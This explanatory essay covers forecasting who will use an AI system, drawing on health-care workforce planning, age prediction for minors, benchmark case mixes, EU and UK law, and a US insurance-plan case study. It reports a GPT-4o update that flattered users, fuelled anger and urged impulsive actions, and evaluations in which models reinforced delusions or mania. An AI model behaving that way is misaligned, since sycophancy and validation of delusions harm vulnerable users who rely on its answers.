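# Forecasting Who Will Use an AI System and What They Will Need

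## What a forecast of users has to predict

A user forecast for an AI system is the developer's estimate, made before release, of who will use the system, how many of those people will be at high risk of harm, and what help they will need. Health services have made such estimates for decades because they must decide the size of a hospital years before its patients arrive. An AI developer works to a shorter timetable, but it too must choose its tests, build its safeguards and hire support staff before it knows its deployment population, the people who will use the system after release. A safeguard is anything meant to reduce harm to users, from a response the model learned in training to review by a person.

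OpenAI staff greatly underestimated how many people would use the chatbot ChatGPT when it launched in late 2022. Some of them bet on how many would try it in the first week, and the highest bet was 100,000, according to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI's president then said that it had reached 1 million users within five days. A betting pool is not a planning document, but it gives an idea of what people inside the company expected. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not know that the launch had happened.

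A developer can also misjudge what people come for. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had checked the update with automated test sets, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No launch test tracked sycophancy. People had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company said "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

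The small trial had looked good, but it relied on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which barely change when a fraction of a percent of users fare badly. A better forecast of who was asking for what would have given OpenAI a reason to test for the flaw in the model, though it would not have revealed the flaw itself.

### Headcount, mix and need per person

To be of use for such decisions, a forecast has to supply three quantities: how many people will come, what shares of them fall into groups with different needs, and how much need each person in a group brings. Together they give the load, meaning the total work that users' needs create in a given period:

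load = N × the sum over all groups of (share × contacts per user × work per contact)

N is the number of users. A contact is one occasion when a user's need requires work by a safeguard or a staff member. The planner can measure that work in minutes, money or computing time.

In a hypothetical example, a service has 1 million weekly users, nearly all of whom need only the product.

| Group | Share | Users | Contacts per user per week | Minutes per contact | Hours per week |
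|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 970,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elevated | 2.8% | 28,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 233 |
| Acute | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 | | | 1,233 |

If the acute share is really 0.4% and the elevated share 2.6%, the elevated group takes 217 hours and the acute group 2,000. The total is about 2,217 hours, 80% more than the original load, with the same headcount. For headcount alone to have that effect, the service would have to grow from 1 million users to 1.8 million. A developer would notice 800,000 extra people, but without some way of telling the groups apart, it would not notice 2,000 people in the acute group instead of the elevated one. Errors elsewhere in the mix matter less. Doubling the elevated share at the expense of the ordinary one adds only 19% to the original load.

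The number of users matters in its own right when failures are rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a model that, on one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A developer that tests the model on a million prompts will most likely never see the failure, but it should happen roughly a hundred times over ten billion prompts from users. So the forecast of N also affects how rare a failure the developer has to worry about.

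The load formula is similar to, but simpler than, one that health planners use. In *Advancing the Population Needs-Based Health Workforce Planning Methodology*, Asamani, Christmals and Reitsma (2021) multiply the number of people in each group (by age, gender, and urban or rural location) by the proportion in a given state of health and by the number of services each person in that state needs. They then use the time per service and the hours one professional works in a year to convert the result into a number of staff. They ran the model for midwives and obstetricians in Ghana. Earlier models of this type held the level of illness constant over time. Asamani and colleagues let it change, and found that holding it constant could have led planners to underestimate the long-term need for staff.

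The parallel fails for the first term, N. A health ministry can start from a census, and everyone in the country belongs to the population whether or not they ever visit a clinic. An AI developer has no census of future users, and people decide for themselves whether to use the system, so N is itself a guess.

A planner also can't assume that headcount and mix will account for most of the change in load over time. The Strategy Unit, an analysis team in England's National Health Service (NHS), divided changes in hospital activity among four factors: population size, age and sex, health status, and a residual that includes things like medical advances. The residual was the main driver in many areas of activity, according to *Do we need more beds* (Morgan, 2026). In terms of the formula, this roughly means that services per person grew for reasons that headcount and mix didn't explain.

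Something similar may hold for chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Message counts are a rough measure of need, and OpenAI excluded users under 18 from the sample. The mix of users was also changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and deeper use in more countries in a single quarter.

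With this much uncertainty in every term, a single figure for the load is of little use. The Strategy Unit criticizes older hospital models for this false precision, for leaving out the population's future health, and for hiding their methods and assumptions. Hon's *Building a model by the NHS, for the NHS* describes the Unit's replacement as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range of results. In the fictitious example, a developer that can only estimate the acute share as between 0.2% and 0.4% should plan for 1,233 to 2,217 hours.

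### Need, demand and use

"Contacts per user" is ambiguous. It could mean the contacts that would benefit people (need), the contacts they ask for (demand), or the contacts they get (utilisation). Health planners have long had trouble with this ambiguity. *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements* describes some planning documents that use the three terms almost interchangeably, and others in which the three are strictly distinct and none can be used to measure another.

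Need is what would benefit a person. Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Need, demand, supply in health care*, define it as "the capacity to benefit from health care", so there is no need for care where no effective care exists. Someone with high blood pressure and no symptoms can need treatment without knowing it.

In everyday usage, demand is what a person asks for. A lonely patient who books a doctor's appointment for company has a demand but no medical need. Rodriguez Santana and colleagues prefer an economist's definition, under which demand is the level of use at which the perceived marginal benefit of care equals the marginal cost of getting it, including travel and waiting as well as money. Demand in this sense can rise with no change in anyone's health because access has become easier, and a chatbot that answers immediately at three in the morning is very easy to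 reach. The rate at which people seek help from clinics may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at which they seek it from a chatbot.

Use is the service a person receives. A patient who attends a pointless follow-up appointment has used a service without needing it. Use also depends on supply, so a clinic with ten slots a day will record at most ten visits, no matter how many people are ill.

An AI developer's logs record what users typed and what the system returned. They therefore show demand and use, but show need only to the extent that users express it. Suppose that half the acute users in the fictitious example never ask for help. Demand would then be 733 hours a week, and a team with 733 hours available would appear to be coping while 500 hours of need went unmet. A forecast based on logged requests for help will repeat that error unless the developer corrects for it. Need is the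 better starting point for deciding which safeguards should exist, though demand may be more practical for staffing a help desk next month.

### Case mix, acuity and high-risk users

A service's case mix is the share of the people it serves who fall into each of several groups with different needs. In the example, the shares are 97%, 2.8% and 0.2%. Hospitals group patients by diagnosis and by the resources they are likely to use. Chatbots have no accepted grouping, and the three groups above are only a convenience.

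Acuity is how severe and urgent a person's need is at a given time. Emergency departments score it when patients arrive. Someone can be an ordinary user in March and an acute one in April, so the share of users who are acute always refers to a stated period. A developer will generally find a larger share over a year than over a week, even among the same people.

A high-risk user is one for whom a wrong or missing response could lead to serious harm. Studies define this group differently. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "high-vulnerability users" for people with compounding risks, such as low income, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical literacy. These are lasting circumstances, so the definition would leave out a prosperous, well-supported person who has sudden chest pain and is at high risk for the next hour.

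The same study offers some evidence that the distinction between users matters for testing. Professionals in health and finance wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered questions that anyone might ask. Another model scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once without the user's profile and once with it. With the profile, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability users and stayed level or rose for low-vulnerability users.

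Kempermann and colleagues then added personal details to the questions, choosing either those that users said they would probably disclose or those that professionals thought most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. This fits the point about logs, since what people tell a chatbot may leave out the details that make an answer dangerous for them. The judge was a model whose scores the researchers had not formally validated against human ratings, and they trusted the direction of the effect more than its size.

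To count high-risk users, a developer needs a detector, which can be a classifier that reads conversations or a human reviewer. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. With the 2,000 acute users of the example, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,800 and misses 200. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 9,980 of the other 998,000 users. It therefore flags 11,780 users in total, almost six times the true number of acute users, so a developer cannot treat the share of users flagged as the acute share.

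A developer cannot measure what share of its users show signs of self-harm or psychological distress if it does not look for those signs. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, for part of ChatGPT's history, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for them.

### Why health care forecasts, and what exists for AI

Hospitals forecast activity because buildings and staff take years to put in place. They also measure how sick their patients are because of how hospitals are paid. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals at rates fixed in advance. A hospital with sicker patients would lose money on them if those rates weren't adjusted for case mix, the mix of conditions its patients have.

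*The Promise and Peril of Healthcare Forecasting* (Wharam and Weiner, 2012) describes the motives of insurers and physician groups. It defines healthcare forecasting as predicting one person's costs or use of care so that someone can intervene, for instance with the diabetic patients most likely to enter hospital next year. Risk adjustment makes groups of patients comparable, mostly so that payment is fair. Actuaries use similar statistics to set premiums and decide who is eligible for cover.

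A forecast of who is at high risk can be used to help those people or to exclude them. Wharam and Weiner report that some vendors openly acknowledged that their tools could help clients avoid high-risk patients, and that some health plans kept people with mental health diagnoses, addictions or language barriers out of disease-management programmes because they expected the programmes to have little effect. An AI developer that could forecast its high-risk users well could similarly add safeguards for them or turn them away. Wharam and Weiner also found little evidence on whether forecasting improved the value of care, partly because it is easier to identify a patient at risk than to change the patient's outcome.

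Applying the whole method to an AI launch is still only a proposal. No published study appears to have forecast headcount, case mix and need per person for an AI system and then checked the forecast against the people who used it.

The nearest existing work is deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

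This method forecasts the model's conduct and takes the users as given. That may be acceptable for a new version of an existing product, because Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to imperfect copies of the production environment, such as the model's tools. They estimated that with a perfect copy, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer with a new product has no earlier conversations of its own to replay. It can use public collections of chats instead, which gave weaker but still informative predictions in the OpenAI tests, but the people in those collections are another service's users. Even OpenAI's own sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and everyone who had declined to let the company use their data to improve its models. People with something painful to discuss may well be over-represented among those who chose the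 more private settings.

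## Intended, foreseeable and actual users

An AI system's intended users are the people its developer designs it for. Its foreseeable users are those whom a sensible person, knowing the product and how people behave, would expect to use it, whether or not the developer wants them to. Its actual users, or deployment population, are the people who do use it.

Suppose a company builds a meal-planning chatbot for healthy adults who want to cook more. Anyone who has worked with eating disorders could predict that some people would use it to eat less and less, and a pharmacist would expect questions from people with diabetes. Six months after the launch, the company finds all of these users in its logs, along with a few thousand nobody there had thought of, who chat with it at night because they live alone.

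A company decides who its intended users are, so evidence cannot prove it wrong about them. Its description of them can still be a poor basis for planning, as it was when people came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

People can disagree about which users are foreseeable. A developer may leave some out, from lack of imagination or because a longer list would bring more duties. After an accident, when everything looks predictable, its critics may include too many. Even when a group is clearly foreseeable, its size is usually hard to estimate. It's easy to foresee that people with eating disorders will try a meal planner, but much harder to predict whether they will make up 0.1% of users or 3%.

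A developer can measure its actual users only after launch, when the safeguards should already be in place. Even then, the number of accounts in the logs may not match the number of users, because a family may share one account and one person may have several. The logs seldom include the traits that matter most, such as age or illness, so the developer has to infer them. They also contain little data on people who tried the system once, got a bad answer and left. Such departures are one of several reasons why actual users differ from the people eligible to use the system.

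### What the law makes providers estimate

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that intention. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. It does not require a bad motive. An example could be a worried parent who mistakes the output of an appointment-booking tool for medical advice.

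The two terms matter most for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or triage emergency patients. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of these systems to evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The Act doesn't require providers to estimate how many people could be harmed.

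Providers have also gained more time. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, instead of 2 August 2026. For systems intended for public authorities, the date is now 2 August 2030.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly. Intended purpose is a concept from product safety law, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, points out that it is an awkward fit for systems that people can use for almost anything. Some providers had already begun to exclude high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies, which reduces their exposure to the rules. CEE Legal Matters gives an example in an article with the same title. If Microsoft forbade customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, and someone at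 a company used it to screen CVs anyway, the company would have changed the system's purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

The ban in that example changes what Microsoft intends, but recruiters can still paste in CVs. If Microsoft knows that they do, it can hardly call the use unforeseeable. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) makes a related criticism of the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse. The definition depends on an intended purpose, and the handbook finds it unclear whether this means the intention of the provider, the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) or a third party. A hospital that gives its patients a general chatbot may have quite different people in mind from the company that built it.

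The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* comes closer to requiring a forecast of users, though only for children. Providers must carry out a children's access assessment. *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes this as a process for establishing whether people under 18 are likely to use the service.

The assessment has two stages. The provider first asks whether children can access the service. If it has no "highly effective age assurance", meaning checks that reliably tell children from adults, Ofcom will conclude that they can, according to the law firm Wiggin. The provider then asks whether the service meets the "child user condition", which it does if a significant number of children use it or if it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number of them. Either actual or foreseeable users can therefore bring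 a service within the rules, so a start-up can be covered before it has any users.

The Act sets no figure for "significant", but specifies that it includes a number that is significant in proportion to the service's UK users. A small site with 500 UK users, 100 of them children, could therefore qualify. Because the wording is "includes", a very large service might also qualify on absolute numbers, for example if 1% of its 20 million UK users (200,000) are children.

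A provider that meets the condition has to assess the risks to children and put measures in place to protect them. It also has to keep its estimate up to date. According to Mondaq's *What is harmful content and what are the key duties*, a new assessment is required every year, before a significant change to the relevant parts of the service, and when there is evidence that age checks have become less effective or that the number of children has increased significantly.

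The duty covers providers of search services and of "user-to-user" services, where people encounter each other's content. Neither category was written with chatbots in mind, but Ofcom told providers in an open letter of November 2024 that a generative AI chatbot can come within the Act if users can share its output with other users, or if it searches more than one website or database. A private chatbot with no search function could therefore fall outside the duty, even if it had more child users than a chatbot that is covered. A company with several services must assess each one separately, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment tool*.

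Makers of medical devices have the most detailed method for describing users. Usability engineering means designing and testing a device so that people can operate it without dangerous mistakes. Its international standard, IEC 62366-1, requires the manufacturer to write down the intended patients, the places of use and a profile of each group of users. A profile covers factors that affect how people handle the device, such as age, training, eyesight and working conditions. For an insulin pump, patients, their parents and ward nurses would each need a profile.

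The manufacturer then tests the device with people from each group. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants per distinct group in the final test. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) that at least one of 15 participants makes it. If one user in a hundred would make it, the chance is only 14%. So the test is good at finding common mistakes within a known group, but it can easily miss rare ones, and it can't find the mistakes of a group that nobody profiled.

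These rules apply to AI software when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A general chatbot that receives many questions about chest pain may not need a user profile, because its developer never offered it as a medical device. Even when a manufacturer writes profiles, they describe users without giving their numbers, so a planner would still have to find the mix of cases elsewhere.

### The population inside a test set

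A developer also assumes a particular mix of users, often without meaning to, when it picks test cases. If 40 of 100 test conversations are suicide emergencies, emergencies get 40% of the weight in the average score, whatever their share of actual use turns out to be.

OpenAI released a set of test conversations about mental health on September 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) similarly states that most evaluations in this area "have focused primarily on emergency scenarios" because of their importance to safety. This left it unclear how models perform across the full range of mental health conversations. People also ask ChatGPT about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or how to support someone they care about.

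MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief and so a weak source for details. The conversations cover non-acute, high-risk and emergency situations and involve four types of user, including teenagers, adults and carers. More than 80 licensed mental health experts from 22 countries helped to develop the benchmark and wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for scoring the answers.

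OpenAI describes the individual conversations as realistic, but the mix of them may not be. A set of 1,215 lifelike conversations could consist entirely of emergencies or contain none. The designers of synthetic cases choose the mix, so a developer would need separate evidence before assuming that each type of conversation is as common in its own traffic as in the benchmark.

Designers are right to include more emergencies in a test than occur in practice. In the fictitious service of the previous section, 0.2% of users were acute. If conversations divided in the same way, a representative sample of 1,215 would contain two or three acute ones, far too few to test anything. But the developer would have to reweight the results before using the average score to forecast how often the model will fail after release.

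Sometimes nobody has chosen the mix. HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, had no labels for medical specialty. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that clinicians later went through the conversations and found 610 relevant to mental health, about 12% of the total. By then several AI companies were using HealthBench as the core of their health testing. A company that published an overall HealthBench score was therefore giving mental health a weight of about 12%, probably without knowing it.

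Other benchmarks cover only people at high risk. *K-Bench* (2026) covers suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, where risks can emerge gradually or occur together. It compares its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI systems, and is apparently the first mental health benchmark to be validated this way. It reports that current models can perform remarkably well.

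A few months earlier, the Seattle company Mpathic had obtained less favorable results from 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation. The models may have improved between the two tests. But the two teams also wrote different patient roles, and a model that handles explicit statements better than hints will score higher on a set with more explicit statements. It's hard to say which result is more relevant to a particular service without knowing how plainly its users express themselves.

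In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. To make the simulations more lifelike, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran the same ones against different models so that differences in scores would reflect the models rather than their users.

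The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence of improvement. But Transluce's simulated users were all in crisis, and the rate among all chatbot users would be far lower. To use these rates in a forecast, a developer would also need to estimate how many of its own users resemble the simulated ones.

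### Minors

Children and teenagers are a hard case because they use products even when those products exclude or restrict them. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13. A 2026 survey of Americans aged 9 to 17 found that 67% had used AI chatbots and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a report by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The survey included children under 13, but these figures don't separate them from teenagers.

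These percentages are shares of children who use chatbots, but a forecast needs the share of users who are children. To calculate that, a planner also needs the number of children, how often they use the service and the total number of users. For example, if 40% of a country's 10 million people aged 9 to 17 have used a certain chatbot, that is 4 million children, including any who tried it only once last year. If half of them use it in a given week, and it has 25 million weekly users of all ages, children make up 2 million of those users, or 8%. If only a quarter of them use it each week and the total stays the same, the share is 4%, although the survey figure is still 40%.

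The developer must also work out which accounts belong to minors. Asking for a date of birth is unreliable because a 14-year-old can type an earlier year. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would automatically give children an under-18 version of ChatGPT. A machine-learning model predicts the user's age from the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use, topics of conversation and the age the user has stated.

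That version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 18, 2026. It is a set of prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on when it knows or suspects that an account's owner is between 13 and 17. One setting, which the teenager can't turn off, reduces sensitive content. Parents who link their account to the teenager's can receive notifications in some high-risk situations.

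Age prediction can be measured by its sensitivity (the share of minors it recognises) and its specificity (the share of adults it leaves in the adult version). OpenAI does not appear to have published either figure for ChatGPT, and outsiders can only test the system with their own accounts.

For a report published in October 2026, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered some chatbot accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

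This result isn't an error rate, because the testers weren't a random sample of teenagers and an account made for testing may lack the months of ordinary activity the model uses to infer age. OpenAI disputed the institute's findings more generally, saying that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which drew on a TechCrunch report. Even if a lack of history explains the failure, it doesn't excuse it, because a real 13-year-old with a new account has no history either, and a plain statement of age ought to be stronger evidence than the time of day someone logs in.

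The institute saw a similar pattern in parental alerts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that had weeks of sensitive conversations. This kind of safeguard may therefore work worst for new users, who are nearly all of the users at launch.

The same report found problems even when the system recognises that a user is a minor. The institute put a set of prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated them on accounts in the new teen version, for a total of more than 4,000. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four cases where it should have, and it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. The institute takes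 money from industry, including makers of some products it tests, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. Even if its scoring was strict, planners shouldn't assume that minors are safe once they are in the right version.

### A worked case

In an invented service with 100 million accounts, one per person, 8% of users are minors. Age prediction recognises 88% of them.

| | Accounts |
|---|---|
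| Minors | 8,000,000 |
| Minors whom the system recognises | 7,040,000 |
| Minors whom the system treats as adults | 960,000 |

A sensitivity of 88% leaves almost a million children in the adult version, and raising it to 95% would still leave 400,000. At 88%, roughly one account in a hundred in the adult version would belong to a minor, so the developer has to design that version with children in mind too.

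Those 960,000 are unlikely to be typical minors. They would include teenagers who lied about their age to get what the adult version offers, and others who write like adults or use the service mostly at night. If these teenagers are also more likely to be in trouble, the system misses a larger share of the risk than of the minors. If the missed minors are mostly mature 17-year-olds asking about coursework, it could miss a smaller share. The developer can't tell which is true from its own count, because it counted the missed minors as adults.

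The errors also affect adults. If the system recognises 95% of adults, it puts the other 4.6 million of the 92 million into the teen version. Suppose the developer adjusts it to classify more users as minors, so that it recognises 95% of minors but only 90% of adults. It then protects another 560,000 minors and restricts another 4.6 million adults, about eight adults for each additional minor.

### The cost to adults

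Critics of stricter age checks point to adults placed in the teen version by mistake, who may have to send a selfie or an identity document to get out of it. Some have no suitable document, and others have good reason not to hand one over, for instance because they have been asking about an abusive partner or an illness they've told nobody about. They may stop using the service or stop being candid with it. Checks that run in the background also reduce privacy, since a model that infers age from topics and times of day has to analyse the behaviour of all users, including adults.

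OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded part of this in a September 2025 post. He wrote that the company might ask for identification in some cases or countries, and that this compromised adults' privacy but was worth it to protect teenagers. The case for that view is that an adult wrongly given the teenage version notices the restrictions and can appeal, whereas a 14-year-old given the adult version has no reason to complain. The harm to the child may also be much more serious than the adult's inconvenience.

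This reply works well for an adult who wants racier fiction and has a passport, but less well for one who can't prove their age, or who needs frank information about drugs or self-harm and can't get it from the restricted version. The error may endanger these adults, so a developer can't assume that only children risk serious harm.

A developer can make the choice easier by including some protections in both versions. If every user in crisis gets a good referral to human help, minors the developer fails to identify will get one too, and no adult will have to prove their age to get it. The developer then needs to know users' ages only for things it would allow adults but not children, such as sexual roleplay, and can reserve strict age checks for those. It would still need to estimate how many users will be minors, but an error in that estimate would do less harm.

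## Why the people who turn up differ from the people eligible

Selection is any process that makes the people who use a service differ from the people who could use it. Some selection is deliberate, as when a teenager lies to a chatbot about their age, but most is unplanned. An eligible person has to get through five steps to become a regular user, and people with great need often get through them at a different rate from everyone else.

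Eligibility rules are the first influence on who turns up, and they can raise or lower the average need of the people admitted. An insurance scheme raises it by admitting only people who are already ill, and a gym lowers it by turning away anyone with a heart condition.

Next, people have to hear about the service, and where they hear about it affects who turns up. If they hear about it from a hospital social worker, most of those who turn up will be ill, whereas an advert on a commuter train will mostly bring in people well enough to commute.

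Joining also takes money, travel, waiting or paperwork. The harder it is to join, the greater the average need among those who do tends to be, because people who expect little from a service won't go to much trouble for it. But illness can leave people poor and tired, so someone who badly needs help may give up on a long form.

People weigh the time, money and effort of using a service against the benefit they expect, and they know things about themselves that the planner doesn't, such as a lump they have put off showing to a doctor. One result is what insurers call adverse selection, in which a policy at any given price appeals most to people who will cost the insurer more than they pay. But the people who turn up can also have less need, on average, than the people eligible, because someone with five chronic illnesses may see little point in a ten-minute video call with an unfamiliar doctor.

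Finally, the mix of users changes as people leave. The average need of the remaining users rises when those who have recovered leave, and falls when people leave because they have become too ill for what the service offers.

### The arithmetic of selection

A step changes the mix only if people with high need pass it at a different rate from the others. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds of high need among users = odds among the eligible × (pass rate of high-need people ÷ pass rate of others)

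With several steps, the planner multiplies by one such ratio for each.

In an invented population of 1 million eligible people, 20,000 are ill and need 20 hours of care a year each, and the other 980,000 are well and need one hour each. The odds of being ill are 1 to 49. A service with a high fee attracts 50% of the ill people and 5% of the well ones. The ratio of those two rates is 10, so the odds of being ill among its users are 10 times as high, or 10 to 49. A phone app that is quick but awkward for complicated problems attracts 5% of the ill people and 20% of the well ones. Its ratio is a quarter, so the odds among its users are 1 to 196.

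| | Ill | Well | Average hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1.38 | 1,380,000 |
| Users of the service with a fee | 10,000 | 49,000 | 4.22 | 249,000 |
| Users of the app | 1,000 | 196,000 | 1.10 | 216,000 |

The app has more than three times as many users as the service with a fee but slightly less work. A planner who multiplied each one's number of users by the population average of 1.38 hours would give the service with a fee about a third of the staff it needs.

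### The Pre-Existing Condition Insurance Plan

The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of March 2010, barred insurers from refusing people because of their medical history, starting in 2014. For the years in between, Congress set aside $5 billion for a temporary Pre-Existing Condition Insurance Plan. Applicants had to have a medical condition and to have been uninsured for at least six months. They paid the standard premium for their area and age, and the plan covered their condition from the first day.

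The actuary's office at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, forecast that 375,000 people would enrol by the end of 2010 and that the money would run out in 2011 or 2012. Enrolment at the end of 2010 was 11,377, according to *Pre-Existing Condition Insurance Plans* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. A year later it was still only about 50,000.

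The forecast of cost per person, by contrast, was too low. According to the Galen Institute, a think tank critical of the Act, actuaries working for the government predicted in November 2010 that medical costs would average $13,026 per enrollee in 2012. California Healthline's *Health Costs for PCIP Enrollees To Be Twice as High as Predicted* reported a later estimate of $28,994 for the same year.

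| | Forecast | Position in late 2011 or early 2012 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollees | 375,000 | about 50,000 | 7.5 times too high |
| Cost per enrollee in 2012 | $13,026 | $28,994 (estimate) | 2.2 times too low |
| The two multiplied | $4.88 billion | $1.45 billion | 3.4 times too high |

The last row is only an illustration, since the two forecasts were made months apart and for different years, but it shows how errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. If about 168,000 people had enrolled, the total would have matched the forecast even though both inputs were wrong by a factor of 2.2. A planner who checked only the budget would have missed both errors.

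### Why few people joined and why they cost so much

GAO attributed the low enrolment partly to the premiums, which officials thought many people couldn't afford. They averaged $407 a month for a 50-year-old, with no reduction for low incomes. The six-month rule excluded other people. Recent insurance was the reason for 45% of refusals in the state-run plans and 69% in the federal one. The federal plan also made it harder to prove illness, because it at first required a refusal from an insurer or an offer that excluded the condition, while most states accepted evidence of a diagnosis.

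Some people had better alternatives. Vermont, where insurers already had to accept people whatever their health, had no members in April 2011. Others had never heard of the plan, partly because officials had limited the early marketing. A rush had been forecast, and they feared enrolling more people than the money would cover.

The same barriers probably explain part of the high cost. Paying $407 a month is poor value for someone with mild asthma but good value for someone about to start chemotherapy, if they can afford it. Because of the six-month rule, every new member had recently gone without cover, and many had put off treatment. The director of the federal office in charge of the plan gave this backlog, which health planners call pent-up demand, as one reason for the costs.

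California expected its new high-risk pool, a scheme for people whom private insurers refuse, to cost about $12,000 per patient a year, but it was paying more than $37,000, according to California Healthline's *Costs Higher Than Expected for Calif. High-Risk Pool*. HuffPost reported that the chair of the state's insurance board said the estimate came from California's older high-risk pool. That comparison was misleading, though it looked reasonable because members of both pools had pre-existing conditions. The older pools, which 35 states had, took people straight from other insurance, and nearly all of them made new members wait 3 to 12 months before covering an existing illness.

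*The Affordable Care Act's Pre-Existing Condition Insurance Plan* (Hall and Moore, 2012) compared the two kinds of scheme state by state. In most states with both, a member of the new plan cost roughly two to four times as much per month as a member of the other scheme. The largest gap was in New Hampshire, at $6,178 against $694. Administrators also sought out very sick people and enrolled uninsured patients who were already in hospital.

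Part of this gap comes from waiting periods, which lower a pool's costs even if its members are just as ill, and Hall and Moore knew of no study that compared the illnesses of the two groups. Still, it is plausible that people who get through a difficult sign-up need more than average. When sign-ups fall far short of the forecast because joining is hard, the planner therefore shouldn't cut the expected workload in proportion.

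### Was the plan a failure?

The Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health care research, defended the programme in 2011. It argued that the forecast of 375,000 may never have been realistic, because so few people had joined the state pools and the six-month rule would strongly discourage enrolment. Many people with chronic illnesses would rather keep a poor policy than go six months without insurance. The law set the rule, so administrators couldn't relax it.

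The enrollment figures support this argument. Some of the state pools dated from the 1970s, and together they had about 227,000 members at the end of 2011. The actuary's office had expected a new scheme with a stricter entry rule to have more members than that within six months of opening.

Hall and Moore also defended the high costs. They thought the plan was doing its intended job of covering people with acute needs and no other option, and the Obama administration said much the same. That is a fair defence of the programme, but it doesn't justify either forecast. If the plan was meant for people in medical crisis, its planners had good reason to expect high bills.

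The Century Foundation, a think tank, was less impressed, calculating that the plan had reached only 0.8% to 1.6% of uninsured Americans with pre-existing conditions. It also found that spending per enrollee was hard to predict even within one state, and that about 4% of enrollees accounted for half the costs.

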